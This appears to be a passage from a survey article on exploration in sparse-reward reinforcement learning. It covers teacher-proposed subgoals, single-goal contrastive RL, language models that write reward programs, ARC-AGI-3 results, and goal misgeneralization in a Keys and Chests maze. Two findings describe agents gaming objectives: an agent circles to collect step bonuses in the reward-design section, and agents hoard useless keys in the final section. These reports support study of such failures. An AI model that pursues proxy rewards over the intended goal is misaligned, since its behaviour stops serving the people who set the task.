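A goal earns the teacher a positive average reward only if the student reaches it in at least t* steps more than 30% of the time. The threshold t* rises by one whenever the student has succeeded in more than t* steps ten times in a row. As the student improves, it reaches the old goals in fewer than t* steps and the teacher loses reward for proposing them, so the teacher has to propose harder ones. In one training run, the teacher began with nearby squares, then proposed goals that required crossing rooms and opening doors, and finally goals that required moving obstacles.

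The teacher also gets a reward when the student solves the task, and another for choosing squares whose contents change between episodes. The second reward favours keys and doors, because they move when the layout changes while the outer walls stay in place. Campero and colleagues consider it a general rule that contains no knowledge of the task. They found that this reward alone was not enough to solve even the medium-difficulty tasks, but it steers the teacher towards useful objects in MiniGrid.

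They tested AMIGo on three sizes of KeyCorridor and on three versions of Obstructed Maze, where keys can be in boxes and objects can block the way. The table gives the task reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs. RIDE is a bonus for actions that greatly change the agent's learned description of its surroundings, and IMPALA is the underlying learning algorithm without intrinsic reward.

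| Method | KeyCorridor, small | KeyCorridor, medium | KeyCorridor, large | Obstructed Maze, easiest | Obstructed Maze, harder | Obstructed Maze, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGo | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| RND | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0 |
| RIDE | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Count bonus | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| ICM | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
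| IMPALA alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMIGo's advantage appears only on the harder tasks, and it did not solve those reliably. In the hardest maze, its reward had a standard deviation of 0.34 across runs, which is what one run with a reward of 0.85 and four complete failures would produce. NovelD later solved some of the hardest versions of Obstructed Maze with a novelty reward instead of subgoals.

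The method also depends on the student failing from lack of skill rather than chance. Åström and colleagues found that their rule for choosing goals of intermediate difficulty did worse on the slippery grid. Even a perfect policy reaches some squares there only part of the time, so the agent kept practising goals at which it could no longer improve. AMIGo's teacher could likewise keep setting such goals in a task with random outcomes.

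*DISCOVER* (2025) reports a larger advantage for self-chosen goals. In its tests, an agent that chose its own intermediate goals learned to reach the target relatively quickly, while methods based on curiosity or reward shaping never reached it, even in the simpler environments.

### Subgoals at the frontier

AMIGo's teacher has to learn by trial and error which goals are worth setting. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, February 2026) introduced SIERL, a method that calculates this from the agent's records. In each episode, the agent first heads for a subgoal at the edge of the region it has explored, and then for the task's goal.

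To find that edge, SIERL measures how familiar the route to a place is. A state that the agent has visited N times has a familiarity of N/(N + 1), and a route's familiarity is the product of its states' familiarities. A route through ten states with nine visits each scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With 99 visits each, it scores about 0.90, but a route through 50 such states scores only about 0.61. Distant places therefore need more visits to each state along the route before they count as familiar. SIERL discards places whose routes score above a threshold and treats the rest as the frontier.

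It then gives each frontier place, together with an action to try there, the cost

cₙʷ × (w₁ × cost to come + w₂ × cost to go)

and usually picks one with a low cost. The cost to come is the estimated number of steps from the start to the subgoal, and the cost to go is the estimate from there to the task's goal. Both come from the agent's Q-values, since every step gives a reward of −1. With equal weights, a place 15 steps from the start and 15 from the goal beats one that is 10 from the start and 30 from the goal. The factor cₙ is larger for rarely visited places, so SIERL prefers subgoals that the agent has already practised a little. The exponent w and the weights w₁ and w₂ are settings.

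In a key-and-door task, SIERL's weak point is its estimate of the cost to go. Until the agent has reached the goal, it has no successful route to base this estimate on. If the network estimates that squares near the goal are only a few steps from it, SIERL could favour the area around the locked door over a key in the opposite corner.

Sotirchos and colleagues used gridworlds without keys, where the agent could only move north, south, east or west. In three Hallway tasks, it had to take two, four or six correct steps along a corridor lined with one-way tiles. In BugTrap, it had to get around a concave wall, and in FourRooms it had to cross a building from one corner to the opposite one. The researchers compared SIERL with ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning with randomly chosen goals, HER and a novelty bonus. They ran each method ten times, and each evaluation included ten attempts to reach the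 task's goal and ten to reach randomly chosen squares.

SIERL learned to reach the end of the corridor in all ten runs of every Hallway task, about as well as the novelty bonus and better than HER or ordinary Q-learning. In FourRooms, it did about as well as HER and worse than the novelty bonus. Its clearest advantage was in reaching arbitrary squares, where it beat every other method in BugTrap and FourRooms. Sotirchos and colleagues therefore overstate SIERL's performance on the task's goal when they say it outperforms the main alternatives both there and on arbitrary states.

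SIERL became notably worse at reaching the main goal in FourRooms when it picked frontier places at random instead of using its cost formula. Removing the familiarity filter made it better at reaching random goals but less consistent at reaching the main one. SIERL needs a separate count for every state and a threshold that suits the size of the world, so it does not yet work with continuous states.

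### One distant goal and nothing else

These methods all give the agent a goal nearer than the final one. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) instead give their agent one observation of the finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin, and no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. The agent tries to reach that state in every episode. In a Princeton news article, *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore* (Schwarz, 2025), Liu explains that researchers don't usually train agents this way "because it seems like a stupid idea".

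The agent uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a). Another turns a possible future state f into a list of the same length, ψ(f). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, φ(s, a)·ψ(f). For each stored action, the algorithm takes a state that came later in the same episode and mixes it with unrelated states. It then adjusts both networks to increase

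log [ exp(score of the true future) / Σ exp(score of each candidate) ]

With four candidates that all score 0, the networks are guessing, and this quantity is log ¼, or −1.39. If the true future scores 2 and the others stay at 0, it rises to −0.34. After enough training, the score measures how likely an action is to lead to a state, compared with how common that state is overall:

φ(s, a)·ψ(f) = log Q(s, a, f) − log ρ(f)

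Here Q(s, a, f) is the value of action a when f is the goal, and ρ(f) is how often f occurs among the future states. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for its goal. Failed episodes are as useful as successful ones for training the networks, because both contain states that follow other states.

Earlier versions of the method collected experience by aiming for goals of varying difficulty. Liu and colleagues changed only this part, so the agent always aims for the final goal when it acts. When it updates its policy, it still uses states from its own past as goals, much as in hindsight replay.

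They tested this on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and on a spiral maze. The table compares the agent with one that acts uniformly at random.

| Task | Successes by a random agent | Average number of episodes to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | 15,895 |
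| Cross a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | 11,724 |

A random agent never succeeded in 600,000 episodes, so its success rate is very probably below one in 200,000. Random success at that rate is too rare to explain first successes after a few thousand episodes.

Before it completed any task, the robot learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. Some of what it did had no obvious connection to the goal, such as hitting the lid until it flipped over. The robot also found different solutions in different runs. In one, it pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while in another it lifted the block and gently put it down.

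In the most relevant comparison, the same algorithm succeeded less often on all four tasks when it used goals that people had chosen, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues also tested RIS, which generates its own subgoals halfway to the final goal, and three versions of a standard algorithm called SAC. One had a sparse reward, one added hindsight replay, and one had a detailed reward that guided it through the task. All of these rarely or never reached the goal, except RIS in the spiral maze.

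The poor result with detailed rewards does not show that they are useless, since SAC's reward rose during training and other researchers had used them to solve these robot tasks. The comparison between single and varied goals is better evidence because the two versions differed only in which goals the agent aimed for.

### Why a single goal leads to exploration

Before the agent has ever reached the goal, its scores for that goal should be meaningless, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards novelty. Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent still explored. They did find that aiming for one goal no longer worked well when they replaced the two separate lists of numbers with a single network that took the state, action and goal together.

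Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They show that, under certain assumptions, the policy behaves as if it received a reward in every state s for how closely that state's list of numbers resembles the goal's:

ψ(s)·ψ(g)

At first, the network gives nearly all states similar lists, so every place looks like the goal. Contrastive training has to tell visited states apart, and the part their lists all share with the goal's doesn't help. Each list is a vector of fixed length, so training gradually replaces the shared part with differences between states. Places the agent has visited without finding the goal therefore stop resembling it, and the agent moves on to places that still do. Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes the states along the successful route more similar to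 the goal, and the agent starts to repeat that route.

This resembles Q-learning with a penalty for each step, where actions keep high values until the agent tries them. Bastankhah and colleagues make the same comparison with R-MAX. The exploration is therefore directed, even without an exploration bonus.

To test whether neural networks were responsible, the researchers replaced them with a table that gave each state its own list of 16 numbers. This version could still solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three positions. Before the first success, states the agent had visited more often had lists less similar to the goal's, and afterwards they had lists more similar to it. When the researchers instead stored a single similarity value for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and still succeeded less often.

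They also changed the lists directly. In a four-room maze, they gave a small patch of floor the same list as the goal. The agent visited the patch much more often, and often detoured there even in episodes where it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided that room and found another route. These tests are stronger evidence than watching the agent because they change the supposed cause without changing the maze.

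An agent that looks for a particular goal may also waste less time on useless novelty. Bastankhah and colleagues compared such an agent with PPO and RND in the four-room maze, in a version where one room had a constantly changing random number, and in a version with an extra dimension that the agent could move through but did not need. The table gives the share of all possible grid cells that each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

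| Maze | PPO with RND | Single-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 90% |
| Random number in one room | 91% | 36% |
| Unneeded extra dimension | 65% | 40% |

The single-goal agent explored the ordinary maze about as thoroughly as RND but largely ignored the additions. Ignoring them helped only a little in the noisy maze, where the agent's success rate fell by about 8%, compared with 11% for RND.

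If the goal does not exist, nothing stops the search. In the tabular version, the agent eventually covered the whole maze. By then no state resembled the goal, and the agent wandered at random. The neural-network version did worse. In a preprint of the original study, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave it an impossible goal in a maze, and it seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored.

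### Do designers have to supply subgoals?

The single-goal experiment shows that an agent can solve a long task with sparse feedback without anyone breaking the task into stages. In these four tasks, human-chosen stages made the results worse. Bastankhah and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on what happened when their agent aimed for random goals instead of the final one. It kept returning to places it should have ruled out, and these places continued to resemble the goal.

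But an observation of the goal contains more information than a reward of 1. In DoorKey, the agent usually still has the key when it reaches the goal, and the door is open. If the observation showed both facts, any state in which the agent holds the key would look a little more like the goal. The designer would have supplied some of the information that subgoals provide, without listing any. If the observation gave only the agent's position, the agent would lose this help and might spend a long time near the locked door before ruling that area out.

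None of these experiments tests the method on DoorKey. The robot tasks have continuous actions, and in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026), Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on contrastive reinforcement learning in discrete environments. Their version, which combines it with PPO, beat earlier contrastive methods on 14 of 18 tasks and matched or beat PPO with detailed hand-written rewards on 12. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that a similar method outperformed an algorithm designed for sparse rewards when several agents had to cooperate.

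More recent work brings subgoals back but has the agent infer them. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, October 2026) describes C-Slerp, a method that learned to stack up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. ICM and RND never stacked eight cubes in a billion steps.

C-Slerp treats each state's list of numbers as a point on a sphere and places intermediate targets, or waypoints, along the arc between the current state and the goal. In the simplest case, if the two are 90 degrees apart and the agent uses two waypoints, these lie at 30 and 60 degrees. The full method also learns a rotation R, because getting from one state to another can be much harder than getting back. To decide how many waypoints K to use, it calculates

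ψ(s)·Rᴷ⁺¹ψ(g)

for each possible K and favours the numbers that give the highest result. A nearby goal may need no waypoints, while a tower of eight cubes may need several. When Park and colleagues fixed the number in advance, the results became substantially worse. This could also help explain why the hand-picked goals did badly in the earlier experiment, since they were the same however much the agent had already learned.

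C-Slerp's waypoints, like the target cells in Go-Explore, are subgoals that an observer can find in the program. But the waypoints are only points on a sphere, and finding out whether one of them stands for something like "holding the key" would take further work.

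## Language models exploring DoorKey and ARC-AGI-3

Most people who see a key and a locked door on a screen go for the key first, because they already know what keys are for. An untrained agent has to discover by chance that the key opens the door. Researchers have measured how much this kind of knowledge helps people, and have tried to give some of it to programs. One recent approach is to use language models, which learn from text that often mentions keys and doors.

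### What people bring to a game

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, and wins by taking a key and then reaching a door. The researchers didn't tell players the goal. They also made versions that each removed one kind of prior knowledge but kept the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version. The table gives the averages.

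| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of button presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as spikes for the key | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
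| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original version, nearly all players reached the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. But players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were (5.9 minutes) than when they couldn't tell what the objects were (2.5 minutes). Dubey and colleagues conclude that people treat anything that stands out as a subgoal worth visiting, even if they don't know what it does.

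When every clue was hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because many players gave up.

To check whether the altered screens were simply harder to read, the researchers trained an agent with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to its type of neural network. These averages exclude failed runs, but they suggest that the agent had little prior knowledge for the changes to disrupt.

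Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another small game, 30 people assumed that the goal was to reach a princess, walked straight to her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that acted at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Exploring by testing what objects do

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent called EMPA. It starts without knowing what a key is, but it assumes that objects come in classes, that all objects in a class behave alike, and that objects affect each other only when they touch.

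EMPA describes each game with a set of rules. A rule might say that touching a box pushes it, or that a door lets the player through only if the player holds a key. Even with just ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules. EMPA compares them using

P(rules | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | rules) × P(rules)

All sets of rules start out equally likely, so the best one is the one that makes the observed events most probable.

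EMPA learns most when it sees objects of two classes touch for the first time, so it plans routes that bring about such contacts. In the two-room key task, it would walk to the key because it had never touched one. This is directed exploration based on classes of object instead of states. Suppose the left room again has ten lamps, which now switch on or off at a touch. A count bonus would reward an agent for finding each of the 1,024 combinations, while EMPA could learn what lamps do by touching one.

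Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied between players, so people could not recognise a key either. The table shows three games with keys. DDQN is a variant of DQN that explores at random.

| Game | EMPA | DDQN |
|---|---|---|
| Bait: push boxes into holes to reach a key | all five levels in under 1,000 steps | two levels in 250,000 steps, no more by 1 million |
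| Zelda: fetch a key while avoiding creatures | all levels within 500 steps | four levels in 100,000 steps, no more by 1 million |
| Zelda with three keys | all levels within 2,000 steps | reached the third level after 800,000 steps and got no further |

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how quickly. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. The comparison with DDQN is less informative, because DDQN starts with no knowledge of objects and is still acting at random after 1,000 steps. The researchers say they don't mean DDQN as a serious account of how people learn.

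In a better test, researchers replaced only EMPA's exploration with epsilon-greedy. The agent then failed badly on games where it had to complete several steps in order before it could find out how to win. Planning didn't help, because the agent could not plan a route to an outcome it had not yet discovered.

EMPA also has advantages over most agents. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it writes its rules in the same language the researchers used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its assumptions less well.

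### Language models that write the rewards

A language model can supply more specific knowledge, such as that keys open doors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the model doesn't play the game itself. It writes the intermediate rewards for a PPO agent:

1. The language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads a description of the task and writes a short program that calculates extra rewards. The program can use information such as the agent's position and what it is carrying.
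2. A PPO agent trains with these rewards for 500 episodes.
3. Automatic checks look for signs of trouble. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggests that the agent is collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task. If both numbers are below 0.1, the bonuses may be too small.
4. The language model receives the results and any warnings, and rewrites the program. It can do this up to three times.
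5. A new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes with the final version.

The table gives the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. In LavaGap, the agent must get past a strip of lava.

| Task | No extra rewards | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
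| KeyCorridor, smallest version | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Extra rewards helped most in tasks where the agent needed a key and rarely succeeded without the added rewards. In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better on average with no extra rewards, probably because they already reached the goal often enough to learn from it. In LavaGap, the difference between using no extra rewards and using the revised ones was small compared with the variation between runs, but agents did clearly worse with the initial rewards.

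The 2.3% success rate on DoorKey 8×8 came after 3,000 episodes, which contain at most 1.92 million steps at the official limit of 640 per episode. The successful A2C runs described earlier needed about 2 million steps on average, so the low rate doesn't show that chance can't solve the task. Still, training without extra rewards for 4,500 episodes, as many as the whole revision process used, raised success only to 4.7%.

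#### Why the rewards failed

The researchers found two common faults in the first attempts. One was rewarding the agent too often. For DoorKey 8×8, the language model wrote a program that gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. If half of its 640 actions were steps forward, it would collect 6.4 points, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The other fault was misunderstanding the software, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. Bonuses too small to matter were less common.

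The researchers' later tests make it doubtful that the automatic diagnosis caused the improvement. During revision, the language model also received a general list of mistakes to avoid, which it had not seen when it wrote its first attempt.

| What the model received during revision | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
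| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

With ten runs each, the researchers could not reliably tell the last two rows apart. They then gave three language models the list and a full description of the software from the start. The first attempts did much better on DoorKey 8×8, reaching 79.2% with Haiku, 91.1% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Revision raised the average in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

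In another procedure, Haiku had the same number of calls and training episodes but received no specific warnings. It wrote two programs, then revised the better one twice. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey 8×8, compared with 94.6% for revision with warnings. Good instructions and a few attempts to choose from seem to explain most of the improvement. The warnings can also do harm, because they sometimes flag a reward that is working. In a test with only three runs, switching off the check for excessive bonuses raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

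#### How strong should a novelty bonus be?

The researchers also trained agents with RND's novelty bonus at three strengths.

| Task | No bonus | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 100% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

In the small grid, a weak novelty bonus did no harm, but one ten times stronger ruined PPO's performance on a task it could solve without a bonus. In the larger grid, the bonus didn't help at any strength tested, and adding RND to the language model's first rewards lowered success from 58.3% to 0.1%. These agents trained for only 3,000 episodes, so a novelty bonus might still help over longer training, as the count bonus did for Kayal and colleagues.

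### Games without instructions

Language models can play key-and-door games, but the instructions often give away the solution. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, the prompt contains a map with the key and door labelled and an explanation that the agent must fetch the key first. This setup can test planning, but not whether the model can discover how keys work.

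ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games, removes this help. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn something new. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. They see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five control keys, undo a move or click on a square. The designers allow no text and no recognisable pictures, such as pictures of keys. But the games still contain distinct objects, which helped the people Dubey and colleagues tested more than familiar pictures did.

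Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level.

The designers also tried to prevent success by luck. They aimed for levels that a random player would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and tested the later levels with up to a million random actions. Only the first level of each game, a tutorial, may be easy enough to win by chance.

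The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI system needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a cap for systems that are much faster than people. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. In practice, the test stops a system after five times the human number, so the slowest possible win earns 4%. Later levels count for more. An agent that wanders for thousands of steps before it succeeds would therefore score almost nothing even if it eventually won.

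#### A key that changes shape

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes ls20, one of the public games, which has a key and a door. The player moves in four directions and can't pick up the key. To make the exit door work, the player has to use an object that changes the key's shape until it is right. The player isn't told any of this, and changing the key earns no points. The only sign of success is that the next level begins.

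The first level resembles DoorKey because the player has to do something elsewhere before going to the door. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning it. The second level adds items that give the player more steps before the level restarts. In the third, the key must also have the right colour. If there were six shapes and four colours, for example, the key could be in 24 states, and the player would have to find the right one as well as the way to the door. By the eighth level, the player sees only part of the map.

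#### Search and learning in the 2025 preview

The foundation tested an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in a competition in July and August 2025, with three public and three private games. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and favoured those actions. It completed 18 levels of the private games and scored 12.58%. In the two-room key task, such an agent would learn to stop walking into walls, but its training would not particularly favour taking the key to the door. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%.

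Rudakov and colleagues took third place with a method that involves no training. It divides the screen into single-coloured shapes and records which actions it has tried in each state. If the current state has an untried action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the shortest known route to a state that has one. This is much like the mapping agent of Koenig and Simmons, except that it first tries clicking on shapes that look like buttons. Without that preference, it would have 4,096 squares to click on in each state of some games.

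The table gives the number of levels solved.

| Agent | Actions per game | Public games | Private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,000 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 writing code | about 4,000 | not reported | 5 |
| Graph search | 4,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Graph search | up to 96,000 | 14 | 16 |

A random agent did slightly better than a language model, although the language model's result comes from a single run. Graph search did better than both, but it struggled with ls20 from the third level on because there were too many states. Its official result was only 12 private levels because of a bug. The program did not mark an action as tried if it restarted the level, so it sometimes repeated the same action forever. The results in the table come from the corrected version.

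### From below 1% to 100%

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Later scores depend heavily on how much the model can remember between actions. The standard setup keeps the notes the model writes in its replies but discards its private reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% to this loss. An adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises older parts of the game when the record gets too long. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that these two changes tripled its scores. The standard setup is deliberately simple so that models from different companies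 face the same conditions.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares the two setups directly. The table also shows two earlier scores.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In November, three more models reached or came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to November 20, gives 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. The setup isn't listed, but the figure for GPT-6 is about the same as Astra's on the adapted setup, so the November scores may come from a similar setup.

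Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the setups differed. On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain for two months. Memory also made a big difference. Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% on the standard setup at its highest effort.

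In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once the best language models have worked out a game's rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games, which is still true of brute-force search.

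Astra's notes partly show how it does this. They record objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code it developed during the games. One note lists which squares to click to rotate or lengthen parts of a machine, and another lists the order in which to change them. In a third setup that let it run programs, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This resembles EMPA's cycle of modelling, testing and planning, although nobody built that cycle into Astra.

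The notes also make subgoals visible, much as Go-Explore's target cells do. In the standard setup, the notes carry information from one action to the next, so what Astra writes can affect what it does later. Changing a game's rules partway through and checking whether Astra changes its plan would be a stronger test of whether its behaviour is goal-directed.

### When every attempt fails

Language models can face the sparse-reward problem during their own training. Developers train them on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it fails. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt i then gets the advantage

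Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

If one of eight attempts passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failed attempt gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, just as Q-learning learns nothing in the key task before its first success. The advantages are also zero if all eight pass, but then the model has less left to learn.

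If the model solves a task on 10% of its attempts, about 19% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. That share rises to 85% at a success rate of 1% and to more than 98% at 0.1%. The exploration is undirected because each attempt is sampled at random, with no record of what the others tried. It often works because the model's earlier training has already made sensible attempts likely, whereas a new DoorKey agent has no preference for fetching the key over turning in circles.

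One response is to reward the model for its best attempt instead of its average attempt. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, explain why this encourages exploration. Suppose a prize has a 75% chance of being in the right-hand box and is otherwise in the left-hand box. With one try, the best strategy is always to open the right-hand box. With two tries, opening the same box twice is pointless. If both tries must use the same probabilities, the best strategy is to choose the right-hand box 75% of the time, which finds the prize in 81% of cases.

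For a task that the model passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With m = 8 and p = 1%, a small increase in p raises this chance about 7.5 times as much as it raises p. When p is already 90%, the same increase has almost no effect. Training therefore concentrates on tasks that the model rarely solves. But this objective doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the model has no success to learn from.

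Nishimori and colleagues tested the idea on game-playing agents, not language models. Their agents estimated the value of retrying instead of replaying each situation, which also allowed values of m that are not whole numbers. On simplified Atari games, the method did better than PPO with an entropy bonus and worked best with m between 1.2 and 1.4. On Craftax, a larger game, it did about as well as carefully tuned PPO with the bonus.

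A more direct way to address failed groups would be to start some attempts partway through a known solution, as Go-Explore's backward algorithm does. In the three-stage example where each stage succeeds one time in 20, a group of 16 attempts from the beginning has only a 0.2% chance of at least one success. If the attempts start after the second stage, the chance is 56%. But the developer needs a correct solution to start from, and may not have one for the hardest tasks.

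Novelty rewards don't require such a solution. The separate explorer models described earlier, which trained on a novelty bonus, scored only 1.6 points higher on mathematics tests than models given four times as much ordinary training.

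## What trained agents pursue in Keys and Chests

An agent that always fetches the key in DoorKey could be using it to reach the goal, or it could have learned to approach keys whether or not they help it do so. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) distinguished these possibilities with a maze game called Keys and Chests, in which some keys can be useless.

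### From scarce keys to plentiful keys

The agent picks up a key by touching it and opens a chest by touching it while holding a key. Opening a chest uses up one key and gives a reward, while picking up a key gives none. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys in the test mazes were useless.

Koch and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes, so it could not succeed by memorising a route. In the test it could still navigate, but it routinely took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

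The measurements give only limited support for this description. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but the agent may simply have had trouble finding the rarer chests, and the researchers don't report how many surplus keys it collected. The detours are better evidence, although the agent loses little reward by making them. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a 50-step detour lowers the value of the last chest by only about 5%.

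### Why useless keys still attract the agent

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game as a gridworld. Goal misgeneralization, now the usual name for what happened here, means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The gridworld's ordinary training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and its test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

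With these numbers, we can calculate what another key is worth. An agent that holds k keys while c chests are still closed can open the smaller of the two numbers. One more key adds

min(k + 1, c) − min(k, c)

chests, which is 1 if k is less than c and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary training maze, the agent never holds more than 3 keys and at least 7 chests are always closed, so every key is worth one chest. In a test maze, seven of the ten keys are worth nothing.

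The rules "fetch a key if there is a chest left for it" and "fetch every key" therefore fit training equally well. Value spreads back from the chests to the keys, as it does from the goal in DoorKey, and the agent never meets a surplus key that would lower the value of keys. The second rule is also simpler, because the agent doesn't have to compare keys with chests. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues suggest that agents also learn to pursue keys because collecting them is a less sparse target than opening chests.

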